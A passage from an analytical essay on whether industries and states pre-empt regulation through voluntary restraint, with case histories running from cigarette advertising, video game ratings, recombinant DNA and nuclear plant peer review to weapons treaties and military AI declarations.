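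Comparing companies within an industry can't show whether a voluntary programme prevented a law, because members and non-members would both escape that law. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the consequences of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry. A better study might follow similar bills through many state legislatures and compare states where companies had restrained themselves for reasons unrelated to politics with states where they had not. For instance, companies in some states might have restrained themselves because their local plants had newer equipment. The researcher would have to count laws that companies had weakened or delayed as well as those they had stopped.

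Innes and Sam avoided some of these difficulties by studying gentler enforcement of existing laws, a benefit that individual companies could receive. They recorded inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act at 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. The table shows the average share of plants that had at least one of each in a year.

| | 1989–91 | 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected: plants of 33/50 participants | 32.3% | 30.2% |
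| Inspected: other plants | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action: plants of 33/50 participants | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Enforcement action: other plants | 6.1% | 10.6% |

Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 joining the programme had reduced inspections by 26 or 37 per cent, depending on the method, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44 per cent. These estimates allow for size, pollution, past violations and local conditions. The EPA had said officially that participants would get no relief from normal enforcement. Innes and Sam think that regulators rewarded participants anyway, and that companies joined partly because they expected this.

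The result depends quite heavily on the adjustments. Without them, average inspections per plant rose by the same amount in both groups, although Innes and Sam argue that participants would have seen a larger increase if they hadn't joined, because regulators were concentrating on bigger companies. Participants' plants also started with more inspections than other plants, so part of the change in the table may be a return to normal. If joining improved a company's compliance in ways the data don't capture, inspectors might also have inspected it less because they had less to find.

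Even if Innes and Sam are right, fewer inspections are a different reward from avoiding a new law. A regulator can inspect a cooperating company less often without doing the same for its rivals, so the company doesn't have to worry about them free-riding.

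## Case histories of regulated industries

Unlike pollution data, histories of single industries can often show what an industry offered, how late it made the offer and how legislators responded. The four industries below fared differently. Congress turned an offer by cigarette makers into a law, let a bill on video games lapse and never passed the bills it considered on genetic research. Nuclear operators began inspecting one another but still got stricter federal rules.

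| Offer | Pressure | Date of the offer | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette advertising code | Health report and proposed federal rule, January 1964 | April 1964 | Mild labelling law, July 1965 |
| End of cigarette commercials on radio and television | Proposed federal ban, February 1969 | July 1969 | Ban signed in April 1970, in force from January 1971 |
| Video game ratings | Senate hearing, December 1993; bill, February 1994 | Promised in December 1993, presented in July 1994 | Bill lapsed without a vote |
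| Limits on recombinant DNA research | Little from outside science until 1976 | July 1974 and February 1975 | Conditions on federal funding, June 1976; bills of 1977 and 1978 failed |
| Inspection of nuclear plants by other operators | Reactor accident, March 1979 | December 1979 | Stricter federal rules from 1980 |

### The cigarette advertising code

On 11 January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General reported that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, announced plans to require health warnings on packs and in advertisements. *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health* (Klebe, 1979), a history written for Congress, traces what followed.

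The nine major cigarette makers announced an advertising code in April. They promised not to use athletes' testimonials or models who looked younger than 25, and not to suggest that smoking was essential to social or sexual success. An administrator from outside the industry could veto any advertisement, and a company that ignored him risked a penalty of up to $100,000. According to Time magazine, the companies were plainly trying to prevent or at least soften the FTC's controls. The companies had begun discussing a code before the Surgeon General's committee reported, though only after checking with the Justice Department that they would not face antitrust action.

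The code did not stop the FTC, which issued its rule in June. But a House committee asked the FTC to delay the rule, and in July 1965 Congress replaced it with a milder law. The law required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", but it prohibited requiring any other warning on packs or, until July 1969, any warning in advertisements. Several members of Congress urged President Johnson to veto the bill because they thought it protected only the cigarette industry. The historian Sarah Milov, whom Friedman quotes on History.com, says the companies wanted regulation to come from Congress because they expected lawmakers to look after them. Lawmakers might have protected the industry without the code, so it is hard to say how much the code achieved.

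On the five questions, the code came after organised pressure had begun, although the companies had started talking earlier. They gave up some familiar advertising campaigns. Their core interest was the freedom to advertise without a health warning, and a stricter rule was more than plausible because the FTC had already drafted one. The companies could also withdraw the concession, and largely did. *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (Richards, Tye and Fischer, 1996) found that the industry quietly dismantled the enforcement system soon after adopting the code and regularly violated its main provisions. The industry nevertheless kept citing the code for decades as evidence that it advertised responsibly. This is close to what the formal models predict for a reversible concession, since the companies kept what outsiders could easily see and dropped the more burdensome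 part.

### Why the cigarette companies wanted to leave television

The second offer began with a complaint from a lawyer, John Banzhaf. In January 1967 he wrote to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, to object that stations carried cigarette commercials but said nothing about the dangers of smoking. Under the FCC's fairness doctrine, a station that aired one side of a controversial public issue had to air the other side too. In June the FCC ruled that a cigarette commercial was one side of such an issue. Stations didn't have to give anti-smoking messages equal time, but they had to give them a significant amount, free if nobody would pay. The usual ratio was one message to three commercials, according to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*.

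In *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell*, Gasch (1971) upheld the ban on cigarette commercials for the majority of the court. Judge J. Skelly Wright dissented, arguing that commercials seemed to have little effect on whether people smoked but were good at making smokers loyal to a brand. Each commercial also brought more anti-smoking messages onto the air, he argued, and those did reduce smoking. He cited a fall in American cigarette consumption before the ban, from 549.2 billion in 1967 to 528.9 billion in 1969. On his account, the industry as a whole was losing customers by advertising, but any company that stopped alone would have lost customers to its competitors.

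To illustrate the trap with invented figures, suppose that each of nine companies can run a campaign that takes $10 million in sales from its rivals. Each campaign triggers free anti-smoking messages that cost the industry $18 million, or $2 million per company. A company that drops its campaign gives up $10 million to avoid a loss of $2 million, so it keeps advertising. When all nine advertise, the sales they take from one another cancel out and each loses $18 million to the messages. All nine would gain if they stopped together, even before counting their savings on commercials.

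The cigarette manufacturers would have had good reason to stop broadcast advertising together even without the threat of a law, but they faced that threat too. The restrictions that Congress had placed on regulators were due to expire on 1 July 1969. In February the FCC proposed to ban cigarette commercials from the air. Its notice, *In the Matter of Amendment of Part* (1969), put the manufacturers' spending on broadcast advertising at $244.4 million in 1967, more than three-quarters of their advertising budget. The FCC also invited broadcasters to give up the commercials voluntarily before it or Congress decided. In May the FTC proposed that every cigarette advertisement should warn of death from cancer and other diseases.

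The companies still had support in the House of Representatives, which voted on 18 June to bar regulation of cigarette advertising for another six years. The existing bar expired before the Senate acted. Three weeks later, on 22 July, Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that all nine manufacturers would stop advertising on radio and television by September 1970, or at the end of 1969 if broadcasters released them from their contracts. The broadcasters had proposed to phase the commercials out over three years, and Time's *Tobacco* reported that Cullman's offer surprised them. The companies asked for protection from antitrust suits because an agreement among competitors not to advertise might be illegal.

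### What the 1970 law did

Congress went further and made their departure compulsory. President Nixon signed the law on 1 April 1970. It did four main things:

- It banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 2 January 1971. Congress had moved the date back by a day so that stations could sell commercials during the New Year's Day football games.
- It changed the warning on packs to say that the Surgeon General had determined that smoking "is dangerous", instead of "may be hazardous".
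- It barred states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, an example of federal preemption.
- It kept the FTC from requiring warnings in printed advertisements until July 1971.

The FCC dropped its own proposal and ruled that broadcasters no longer had to carry anti-smoking messages. Many continued to air them as a public service, but far fewer than before. The manufacturers moved much of their advertising to newspapers and magazines, where no fairness doctrine applied. The ban also prevented free-riding, since no company could go back on the air while its rivals stayed off. Broadcasters lost around $220 million a year in revenue, and they, rather than the cigarette makers, asked Gasch's court to strike the law down.

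The 1969 offer came very late, with two federal rules pending, and the industry may have gained from it overall. The industry's core interests were selling cigarettes and advertising them in print without a warning, and the threat was highly plausible. The companies could have reversed a voluntary withdrawal, but the law removed that option, and they had good reason to welcome this. The offer therefore began as a pre-emptive concession and ended up closer to regulation-seeking.

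How much the industry gained is less certain than Wright believed. He thought smoking rose again as soon as the commercials and the replies to them left the air, which he dated to January 1970. They left in January 1971, so the increase he described, to 536.4 billion cigarettes in 1970, happened while both were still being broadcast. Doron, a political scientist, also considered the ban fully compatible with the industry's self-interest. *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, however, argues that the ban weakened competition between brands, which raised prices and so reduced smoking. If that is right, the ban could have helped both public health and the companies' profit margins.

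Studies of share prices haven't settled whether the ban was a good bargain for the industry. Wooster and Gallet (2005) estimated that anti-smoking policies between 1964 and 1971 cost the industry about $1.5 billion, but their total covers 23 separate dates, so the ban itself could still have been worthwhile. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, looked at the ban itself and found results that conflict with an earlier study.

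### Video game ratings

On 9 December 1993, two Senate subcommittees held a hearing on violence in video games. The senators were particularly concerned about *Mortal Kombat*, in which a player could tear out an opponent's spine, and *Night Trap*, which used filmed actors. Senator Joseph Lieberman wanted parents to know what was in a game before they bought it. The industry announced the same day that it would develop a common rating system.

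In February 1994 Lieberman introduced the Video Game Rating Act, which would have set up a temporary federal commission to spend its first year helping companies develop voluntary ratings. If the commission then found the ratings inadequate, it could have imposed its own requirements. The bill also offered an antitrust exemption so that competitors could work on the ratings together.

The publishers formed a trade association that spring and presented their new Entertainment Software Rating Board to Congress in July. Lieberman and his main ally, Senator Herb Kohl, were satisfied. Neither chamber voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

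The industry pre-empted Lieberman's bill, but it gave him most of what he asked for, since the bill treated compulsory ratings as a last resort. The companies avoided a federal body with the power to judge and replace their ratings, so they kept control over where to draw the line between games for teenagers and games for adults. In the earlier models, this corresponds to a concession almost as large as the law would have required, with the companies setting its terms.

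The video game industry's common rating system is a weak example of early restraint by a whole industry, because the companies agreed on it only when senators were already holding hearings. Sega, which made one of the two leading consoles, had introduced its own ratings earlier in 1993, but Nintendo, which made the other, did not use them. The concession was modest, since publishers only had to submit each game for review and accept that some shops would refuse the most extreme ones. They were protecting their freedom to make violent games and sell them to adults. A federal commission was a real possibility, although the bill to create one was still in committee and courts might have found that compulsory ratings violated freedom of speech.

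The industry could in theory have abandoned its rating board once Lieberman lost interest, but a publisher that left would have had trouble selling its games, because the console makers and large retailers insisted on a rating. Their insistence gave the scheme much more force than the cigarette code ever had.

Labels on the boxes did not stop children from buying the games. In 2000, the FTC sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds into shops to buy games rated for players aged 17 and over, and they succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts. In the survey the FTC published in 2011, the figure was 13 per cent. Most of the improvement came long after the 1994 bill had lapsed, in years when the FTC was checking shops and politicians were again proposing laws.

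The ratings also helped the industry in court, a benefit nobody could have counted on in 1994. California banned the sale of violent video games to minors in 2005, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Scalia's majority opinion rested mainly on freedom of speech, but he also reasoned that the voluntary ratings already gave parents so much control that the small remaining gap could not justify the law.

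### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species, and to insert it into bacteria, which would then copy it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked him what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

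In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories included several of the people best placed to do this work. They had no power to stop anyone else, but almost all scientists appear to have respected the pause.

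About 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene, while riskier ones needed sealed cabinets, special air handling or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do with the methods of the time.

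The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its grants. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, and this gap was one of the main arguments for a law.

Harvard's plans for a new laboratory caused public controversy, and in the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings and called a temporary halt to the riskier recombinant DNA work. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to extend controls to everyone doing such research. Many scientists worried most about Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, which would have created a national commission to regulate the research. Scientific societies lobbied hard against it, and new evidence suggested that the standard laboratory strain of E. coli was very unlikely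 to cause an epidemic. Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill that September, and by the end of 1978 every bill had failed. The NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially from January 1979.

Of the four industries, this one most plausibly acted before outside pressure. No bill was pending in 1974, and the public had barely heard of the technique. The pause was a real sacrifice because it delayed exciting work in a competitive field for about seven months, and the later guidelines required expensive laboratories. The core interest, if there was one, was scientists' freedom to choose their own experiments. A strict law was only a remote possibility in 1974 but had become a serious one by 1977. Scientists could have ended the original pause at any time, but they could not easily ignore the guidelines once their funding depended on compliance.

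These answers suggest that the scientists' caution was sincere. Berg had delayed his own experiment when no legislator was watching, and the letter's signers were restricting themselves first. The letter also told the world about a danger it had not known existed, so it seems unlikely to have been a calculated attempt to prevent a law. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who attended Asilomar, feared that any formal recommendations would become legislation. They did not, but publicity about the risks probably helped prompt the bills of 1977.

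The evidence of self-interest is stronger for Asilomar than for the original letter. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable if an experiment hurt someone. Kennedy complained afterwards that scientists had made public policy in private. Susan Wright's history *Molecular Politics* (1994) argues that the organisers defined the problem narrowly, as keeping organisms inside the laboratory. Experts could answer that question themselves, but it would have taken a much wider debate to address whether anyone should be altering organisms in this way or might use the technique to make weapons.

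Both accounts could be true of the same scientists, who might honestly have feared an accident and also believed that Congress would write foolish rules. The threat of a law faded just as the evidence of danger weakened, so cautious and calculating scientists would both have wanted looser rules in 1979. Knowing whether the limits outlasted the threat therefore doesn't help decide between the two accounts.

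### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed a clear warning to the operators in Pennsylvania.

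In the summer of 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the US electricity companies that ran nuclear plants announced plans for an organisation to set standards and inspect their plants. A presidential commission recommended something similar in October, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December. Every US company with a nuclear plant joined.

INPO was a reaction to an accident, not an early concession. The industry already had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close any plant in the country. After the accident, the NRC stopped issuing new operating licences, and in 1980 it adopted a long list of new requirements. The operators could not have hoped to avoid regulation. Their main interest was being allowed to keep running reactors, which another serious accident might have ended. The programme was expensive because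 companies had to lend experienced staff to inspect other plants and had to fix the problems inspectors found in their own.

An INPO team, including staff from other companies' plants, spends about two weeks at a site and usually returns about every two years. The team watches people work and reads their procedures, and the plant then receives a grade from 1 (best) to 5. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the institute by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how its president revealed the grades at a private annual meeting of the companies' chief executives, where those with bad plants had to face peers whose businesses they were putting at risk.

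Companies faced financial sanctions as well as embarrassment. In 1980 they set up a mutual insurer to cover the cost of buying replacement electricity after an accident, which can be enormous. Only INPO members could get this insurance, and a plant's grade could affect its premium. A company could leave INPO, but it would lose this coverage. Because the companies shared the cost of claims, each also had a financial stake in how well the others ran their plants.

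The influence of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, ultimately depended on the threat of action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The NRC shut the plant down in March 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. When the owner proposed a recovery plan, INPO told the owner's board that the plan did not deal with the failures at the top of the company, and the senior executives soon left. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no comparable threat from a regulator to support it.

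The operators pre-empted one rule for a while. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or guidance on training plant workers. In 1985 the NRC decided to rely on INPO's accreditation of training programmes instead of writing binding rules. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and a federal appeals court held in 1990 that Congress had wanted mandatory requirements. The NRC issued them in 1993, though it still treated INPO's accreditation as a good way to meet them.

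American nuclear plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 1990s than in 1980. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC was demanding changes in the same years, and outsiders can't easily separate their effects. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential so that workers will speak frankly, and in 1992 an appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Peer inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

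### The trouble with remembered cases

These four industries were chosen because their outcomes differed, so they can't show how often pre-emption works. If companies offered voluntary concessions 100 times, and legislators ignored 90 of the offers and passed the laws they had planned, someone looking for one example of each outcome would choose much the same cases as if 90 of the offers had succeeded.

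Famous cases are also unrepresentative, because people remember the ones with a Senate hearing, an accident or a lawsuit, and in those the offer usually came late. Klebe's history describes a much clearer example that is rarely mentioned. In August 1970 the FTC proposed requiring cigarette companies to disclose tar and nicotine levels in their advertisements. It suspended the proposal in December, when the companies agreed to do so voluntarily, and within a year every cigarette advertisement complied. Other industries may have made many little-known bargains like this, as well as offers so early that no regulator ever proposed a rule.

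The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA is remembered too fondly. AI researchers met at the same conference centre in January 2017 to agree on principles for their own field. They would probably have chosen another venue if gene-splicing had caused an epidemic in 1980, or if a rival laboratory had ignored the pause on experiments and won a Nobel Prize for its work.

Even a very detailed history covers only one course of events. Lieberman's bill might have died in committee even without ratings, and the new safety evidence might have defeated Kennedy's even if nobody had met at Asilomar. The dates rule out some explanations, such as Wright's account of smoking in 1970, but several usually remain possible.

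Evidence about motives is also very uneven. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to open their files, so historians can read internal documents that executives never meant to publish. *Inhaling Democracy* cites a memo of a 1969 meeting in Hamburg showing that West German cigarette makers were willing to give up television advertising if the pressure for a law became too great. In Lebanon in 2000, according to *The tobacco industry’s thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*, people working for the industry planned to list the marketing practices it might concede, "preferably voluntarily", and hoped to settle the matter for years. Historians have far fewer such documents from video game publishers or electricity companies. The tobacco industry may have been more cynical than the others, but it would look that way in any case because more of its private papers are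 available.

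## Case histories of states, from weapons rules to AI

Governments often open their diplomatic files after a few decades, so historians can sometimes read what officials privately hoped to gain by accepting a rule. States accept rules for different reasons than companies do. A legislature can impose a law on a company that objects to it, but a treaty generally binds only the states that agree to it, so a powerful state can refuse to sign one it dislikes.

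A state that refuses can still suffer for it. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) argues that states can enforce international law without police or armies, by denying offenders the benefits of cooperation. Before a rule exists, much of the pressure comes from embarrassment. Giovanni Mantilla's *Social Pressure and the Making of Wartime Civilian Protection Rules* describes how weaker states can move stronger ones by threatening them with disgrace, without offering money or using force. Voters may add to the pressure if they dislike seeing their country oppose a humanitarian cause.

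A treaty campaign adds another risk for unwilling states, because willing ones can write a strict treaty without them. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, yet it used almost none over the next two decades. The regulatory threat to a state is therefore that others may write a stricter rule and that staying outside it may be damaging.

States also restrain themselves in the hope that a rival will do the same, a motive that is easy to confuse with pre-emption. A government that gives up a weapon may care much more about its enemy's arsenal than about any treaty.

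### Rules for civil wars, 1949

In 1949 governments met in Geneva to revise the Geneva Conventions, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in war. The existing conventions had been written for wars between states. After the atrocities of the Spanish Civil War, several small European and Latin American countries wanted to extend protection to civil wars.

Britain and France objected because, according to Mantilla (2020), they feared unrest in their colonies, and France was also politically fragile at home. They warned other governments that the rule would encourage rebellion and protect rebels, but failed to frighten them. The Soviet Union loudly supported the proposal and scorned the two empires for opposing it. British and French diplomats saw the hypocrisy, but the conference was attracting publicity and they were nearly alone.

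They asked their capitals for more flexible instructions and then helped lead the drafting. The result was Common Article 3, so called because it appears in all four of the 1949 conventions. It requires humane treatment for people who are not fighting or have stopped, and forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking and executions without a proper trial. It applies to any "armed conflict not of an international character", but does not define the term. A government facing a revolt could therefore call the revolt a disturbance or terrorism and deny that the article applied. Mantilla names Kenya, Aden and Algeria among the places where states exploited this gap.

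Britain and France gave up the claim that a government's treatment of rebels was entirely its own business. They kept much of their freedom to decide whether the binding rule applied, and they could still prosecute rebels as criminals. They made this concession very late, when the pressure was already intense. It weakened the rule but did not prevent it.

The evidence about motive is unusually good because *Forum Isolation*, Mantilla's study of the negotiations, draws on archives in several countries. It concludes that Britain and France deliberately made the rule ambiguous. But British officials also discussed how the rule might work in practice, so they may have expected to follow it at least some of the time. *CAB129-33*, a Cabinet paper in the National Archives, records that most members of a committee thought a civil-war provision could take effect through consent given to a third party,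 such as the Red Cross, without the government formally recognising the rebels as belligerents.

### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. Government agencies had concluded after a six-month policy review that these weapons offered no compelling military advantage. Germs act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

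This was a larger sacrifice than most voluntary limits that companies have offered, since the United States had working factories and a stockpile. But Nixon kept the weapons that the armed forces valued more. The country could still retaliate with chemical weapons, and it continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. His announcement also left out toxins, which are poisons made by living things, but he renounced those too in February 1970, after members of Congress noticed the omission.

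The United States was already under considerable pressure. Britain had presented a draft treaty against biological weapons that summer, and thousands of sheep had died near an army test site for nerve gas in Utah the year before. But the scandals over the sheep and the herbicides were both about chemicals. If the aim was to answer critics who were mainly angry about those, giving up biological weapons was an easy way to do it, but it had limited success. Three weeks later the UN General Assembly voted by 80 to 3 that international law already prohibited tear gas and herbicides in war. The United States voted against.

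Historians still disagree about why Nixon gave up biological weapons. According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, criticism over Vietnam was a likely factor, and American planners plausibly also feared that the weapons would become a "poor man's atomic bomb" for hostile countries. Secret American trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, so on this account Nixon misled people by saying they weren't worth having. If so, his motive was similar to DuPont's in supporting a ban on the chemicals it could most easily replace, because a country with a large nuclear arsenal loses little when everyone gives up a cheaper weapon.

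Nixon supported the principles of the British draft treaty on the day of his announcement, rather than using the announcement to avoid a treaty. American restraint helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1972. By then the United States was destroying its stockpile, which made the policy much harder to reverse than a presidential statement alone. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, the rival most Americans were worried about, signed it while secretly building a far larger programme.

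### How reluctant states shaped the 1980 weapons convention

The clearest records of states trying to soften a rule come from talks on conventional weapons, those that are not nuclear, chemical or biological. From the late 1960s, Sweden, Mexico and other states outside the Cold War alliances campaigned to ban weapons such as napalm. They had enough votes in the United Nations to make open refusal embarrassing. *Deflective Cooperation* (Mantilla, 2023) uses archives to show how opponents of the bans responded.

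The campaign's opponents joined the talks and tried to steer them. In late 1974 Soviet diplomats approached the Americans about working together to slow the campaign, and Western governments coordinated with them despite the Cold War. British and American experts drafted mild rules on landmines before the campaigners could get strict ones. The opponents also looked for a weapon they could ban without giving anything up. Swiss delegates happened to propose banning bombs whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, which reportedly no state possessed, and Western governments quickly took up the idea.

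In early 1977, David Hughes-Morgan, a British negotiator, wrote that Britain would ideally be "thoroughly hypocritical", appearing to help while making sure that the work "makes no real progress". He did not expect anybody to say this in public. Such frank statements are rare in the history of voluntary restraint, and this one leaves little doubt about the motive of at least one important participant.

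Governments finished the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980. It restricted landmines, booby traps and incendiary weapons but had no means of verification or enforcement. Opponents of restrictions avoided bans on any weapon they valued, but they made some real concessions. A week before the negotiations ended, the American delegation accepted limits on using incendiary weapons against civilians in sparsely populated areas, and the Soviet Union then had to do the same.

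The campaigners also won a regular conference to review the treaty. In 1977 Mexico had proposed a permanent commission to review weapons, but the proposal fell just short of the two-thirds majority it needed. In the 1980 talks Mexico pushed for a way to revise the treaty, which led to the review conference. Opponents accepted the conference because they expected it to work by consensus. Its formal rules allow a two-thirds vote, but governments have kept to an informal practice of deciding only what everyone can accept, so a few states can block a stricter rule.

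Mantilla's account relies on British, American, French, Mexican and Red Cross files, so it shows Soviet motives mostly as Western diplomats reported them. Soviet diplomats may have had reasons they did not disclose.

### Blinding lasers, 1995

The first review conference, in 1995, agreed to ban lasers that blind soldiers before any army had used them widely. Sweden and the Red Cross had been trying to outlaw them since the 1980s. In 1995 Human Rights Watch published evidence that the United States was developing several such weapons. American officials had resisted a ban because they worried it would cover other military lasers.

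On 1 September, a few weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and said it supported negotiations on a ban. In October the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that campaigners had criticised, and on 13 October the conference agreed a treaty protocol against blinding lasers.

The United States gave up blinding lasers, a weapon that it had spent money on but hardly needed. It kept lasers for measuring distances, marking targets and damaging enemy sensors, even if they sometimes blinded people by accident. The protocol makes the same exception. It also prohibits using or transferring blinding lasers but not developing or owning them.

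Pressure was already high in September, so the policy came late, like the cigarette companies' offer to leave television. Unlike that offer, it did not protect the main product from a new restriction, because nobody in Vienna was close to banning range-finders, though it may have helped ensure that nobody tried. The Pentagon had another reason to want a treaty. A Chinese company was advertising a laser that could damage eyesight, and American soldiers and pilots could have been among its victims.

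The policy was easy to reverse on paper, and the United States did not accept the protocol as binding law until 2009, but it kept to the limit in the meantime. Its caution may have been sincere, or its armed forces may have found no good use for the weapon.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published a report calling for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. Two days later, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on the subject.

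Pentagon staff had been working on the directive for more than a year, so it was not a hurried response, though the dates alone might suggest one. It also came before the organised campaign for a ban, which began in April 2013, and before international negotiations, which began in 2014. Academics had started to warn about such weapons, and officials may have expected more criticism, but on timing alone the directive is one of the better candidates for early restraint by a state.

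The directive is a much weaker example when judged by how much the state gave up. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define the appropriate level or ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Several kinds are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need.

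The core interest is the freedom to build weapons that could matter in a war with a technologically advanced enemy. A stricter rule was only a distant possibility in 2012. An approval process can also make a new weapon easier to develop, because engineers and military planners know what they will have to demonstrate. Commanders have their own reasons to distrust a weapon that might attack the wrong people. Much of the directive could therefore have been written even if no one had been considering a treaty.

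The Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time. Its January 2023 revision kept the review and the standard of human judgment. The revision added the department's principles on AI ethics, but also exempted supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles against attack. The limits were no stricter overall, although the demand for a treaty was much stronger than in 2012. If the government had been adjusting its limits to the threat of a law, it would probably have tightened them.

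### A declaration instead of a treaty

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have had to work within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum that reluctant states helped to shape in the 1970s. Governments began discussing these weapons there in 2014 and by 2019 had agreed on eleven guiding principles, none of them legally binding. Mantilla writes that deciding by consensus is still obstructing rules on autonomous weapons, just as it held up a landmine ban until supporters left to write their own treaty.

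The United States has openly offered non-binding alternatives to a treaty. At talks in December 2021, an American delegate rejected a binding treaty and suggested a voluntary code of conduct. In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, American officials presented a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The following week, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a treaty. Both meetings had been planned well in advance, so we can infer little from the dates about who was responding to whom.

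Governments that endorse the declaration promise to check that military AI complies with international law, test it thoroughly, train the people who use it and have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses. They also promise to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. The United States already required most of these precautions of its own forces, so its concession was close to a promise to do what it would have done anyway. Endorsing the declaration may have been a considerably larger concession for a smaller state with no policy of its own.

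Demand for a treaty continued to grow, so if the declaration was meant to quieten the campaign, it did not succeed. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for binding rules by 2026. That December the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. The United States voted in favour, but a state can support discussion of a problem and still oppose a treaty on it.

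The declaration may have had more effect on governments in the middle. A US ally under some pressure from its voters can endorse the declaration to show that it takes the problem seriously, and avoid a quarrel with Washington over a ban. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Some states have both endorsed the declaration and supported negotiations on a treaty, so for those states, at least, the declaration did not replace a treaty.

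### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers have made several promises about AI that seem to cost them almost nothing. The wording has varied more than the headlines suggested.

| Date | Who made the statement | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | United States, Britain and France | Every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons |
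| February 2023 | United States, in the first version of its declaration on military AI | The same |
| November 2023 | States endorsing the revised declaration | No mention of nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not joined the earlier statements, so its agreement was new. But the promise was much narrower than the one the three Western powers had made. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, as promised, but would base it on the system's false report.

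Neither government gave up anything it was known to want, since no leader has an obvious interest in handing this decision to a computer. Both kept the freedom to use AI in warning systems, intelligence and planning. Experts and some other governments had raised the danger, but no binding rule was close. The statement provided no way to check compliance. It somewhat resembles the 1980 ban on weapons that nobody possessed, but here each country might worry about what the other would do in a crisis, so even an obvious promise could slightly reassure both.

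### The US–China channel of 2026

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American text refers to "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text refers to AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* on 26 September, three days before Trump signed the Accord with American companies.

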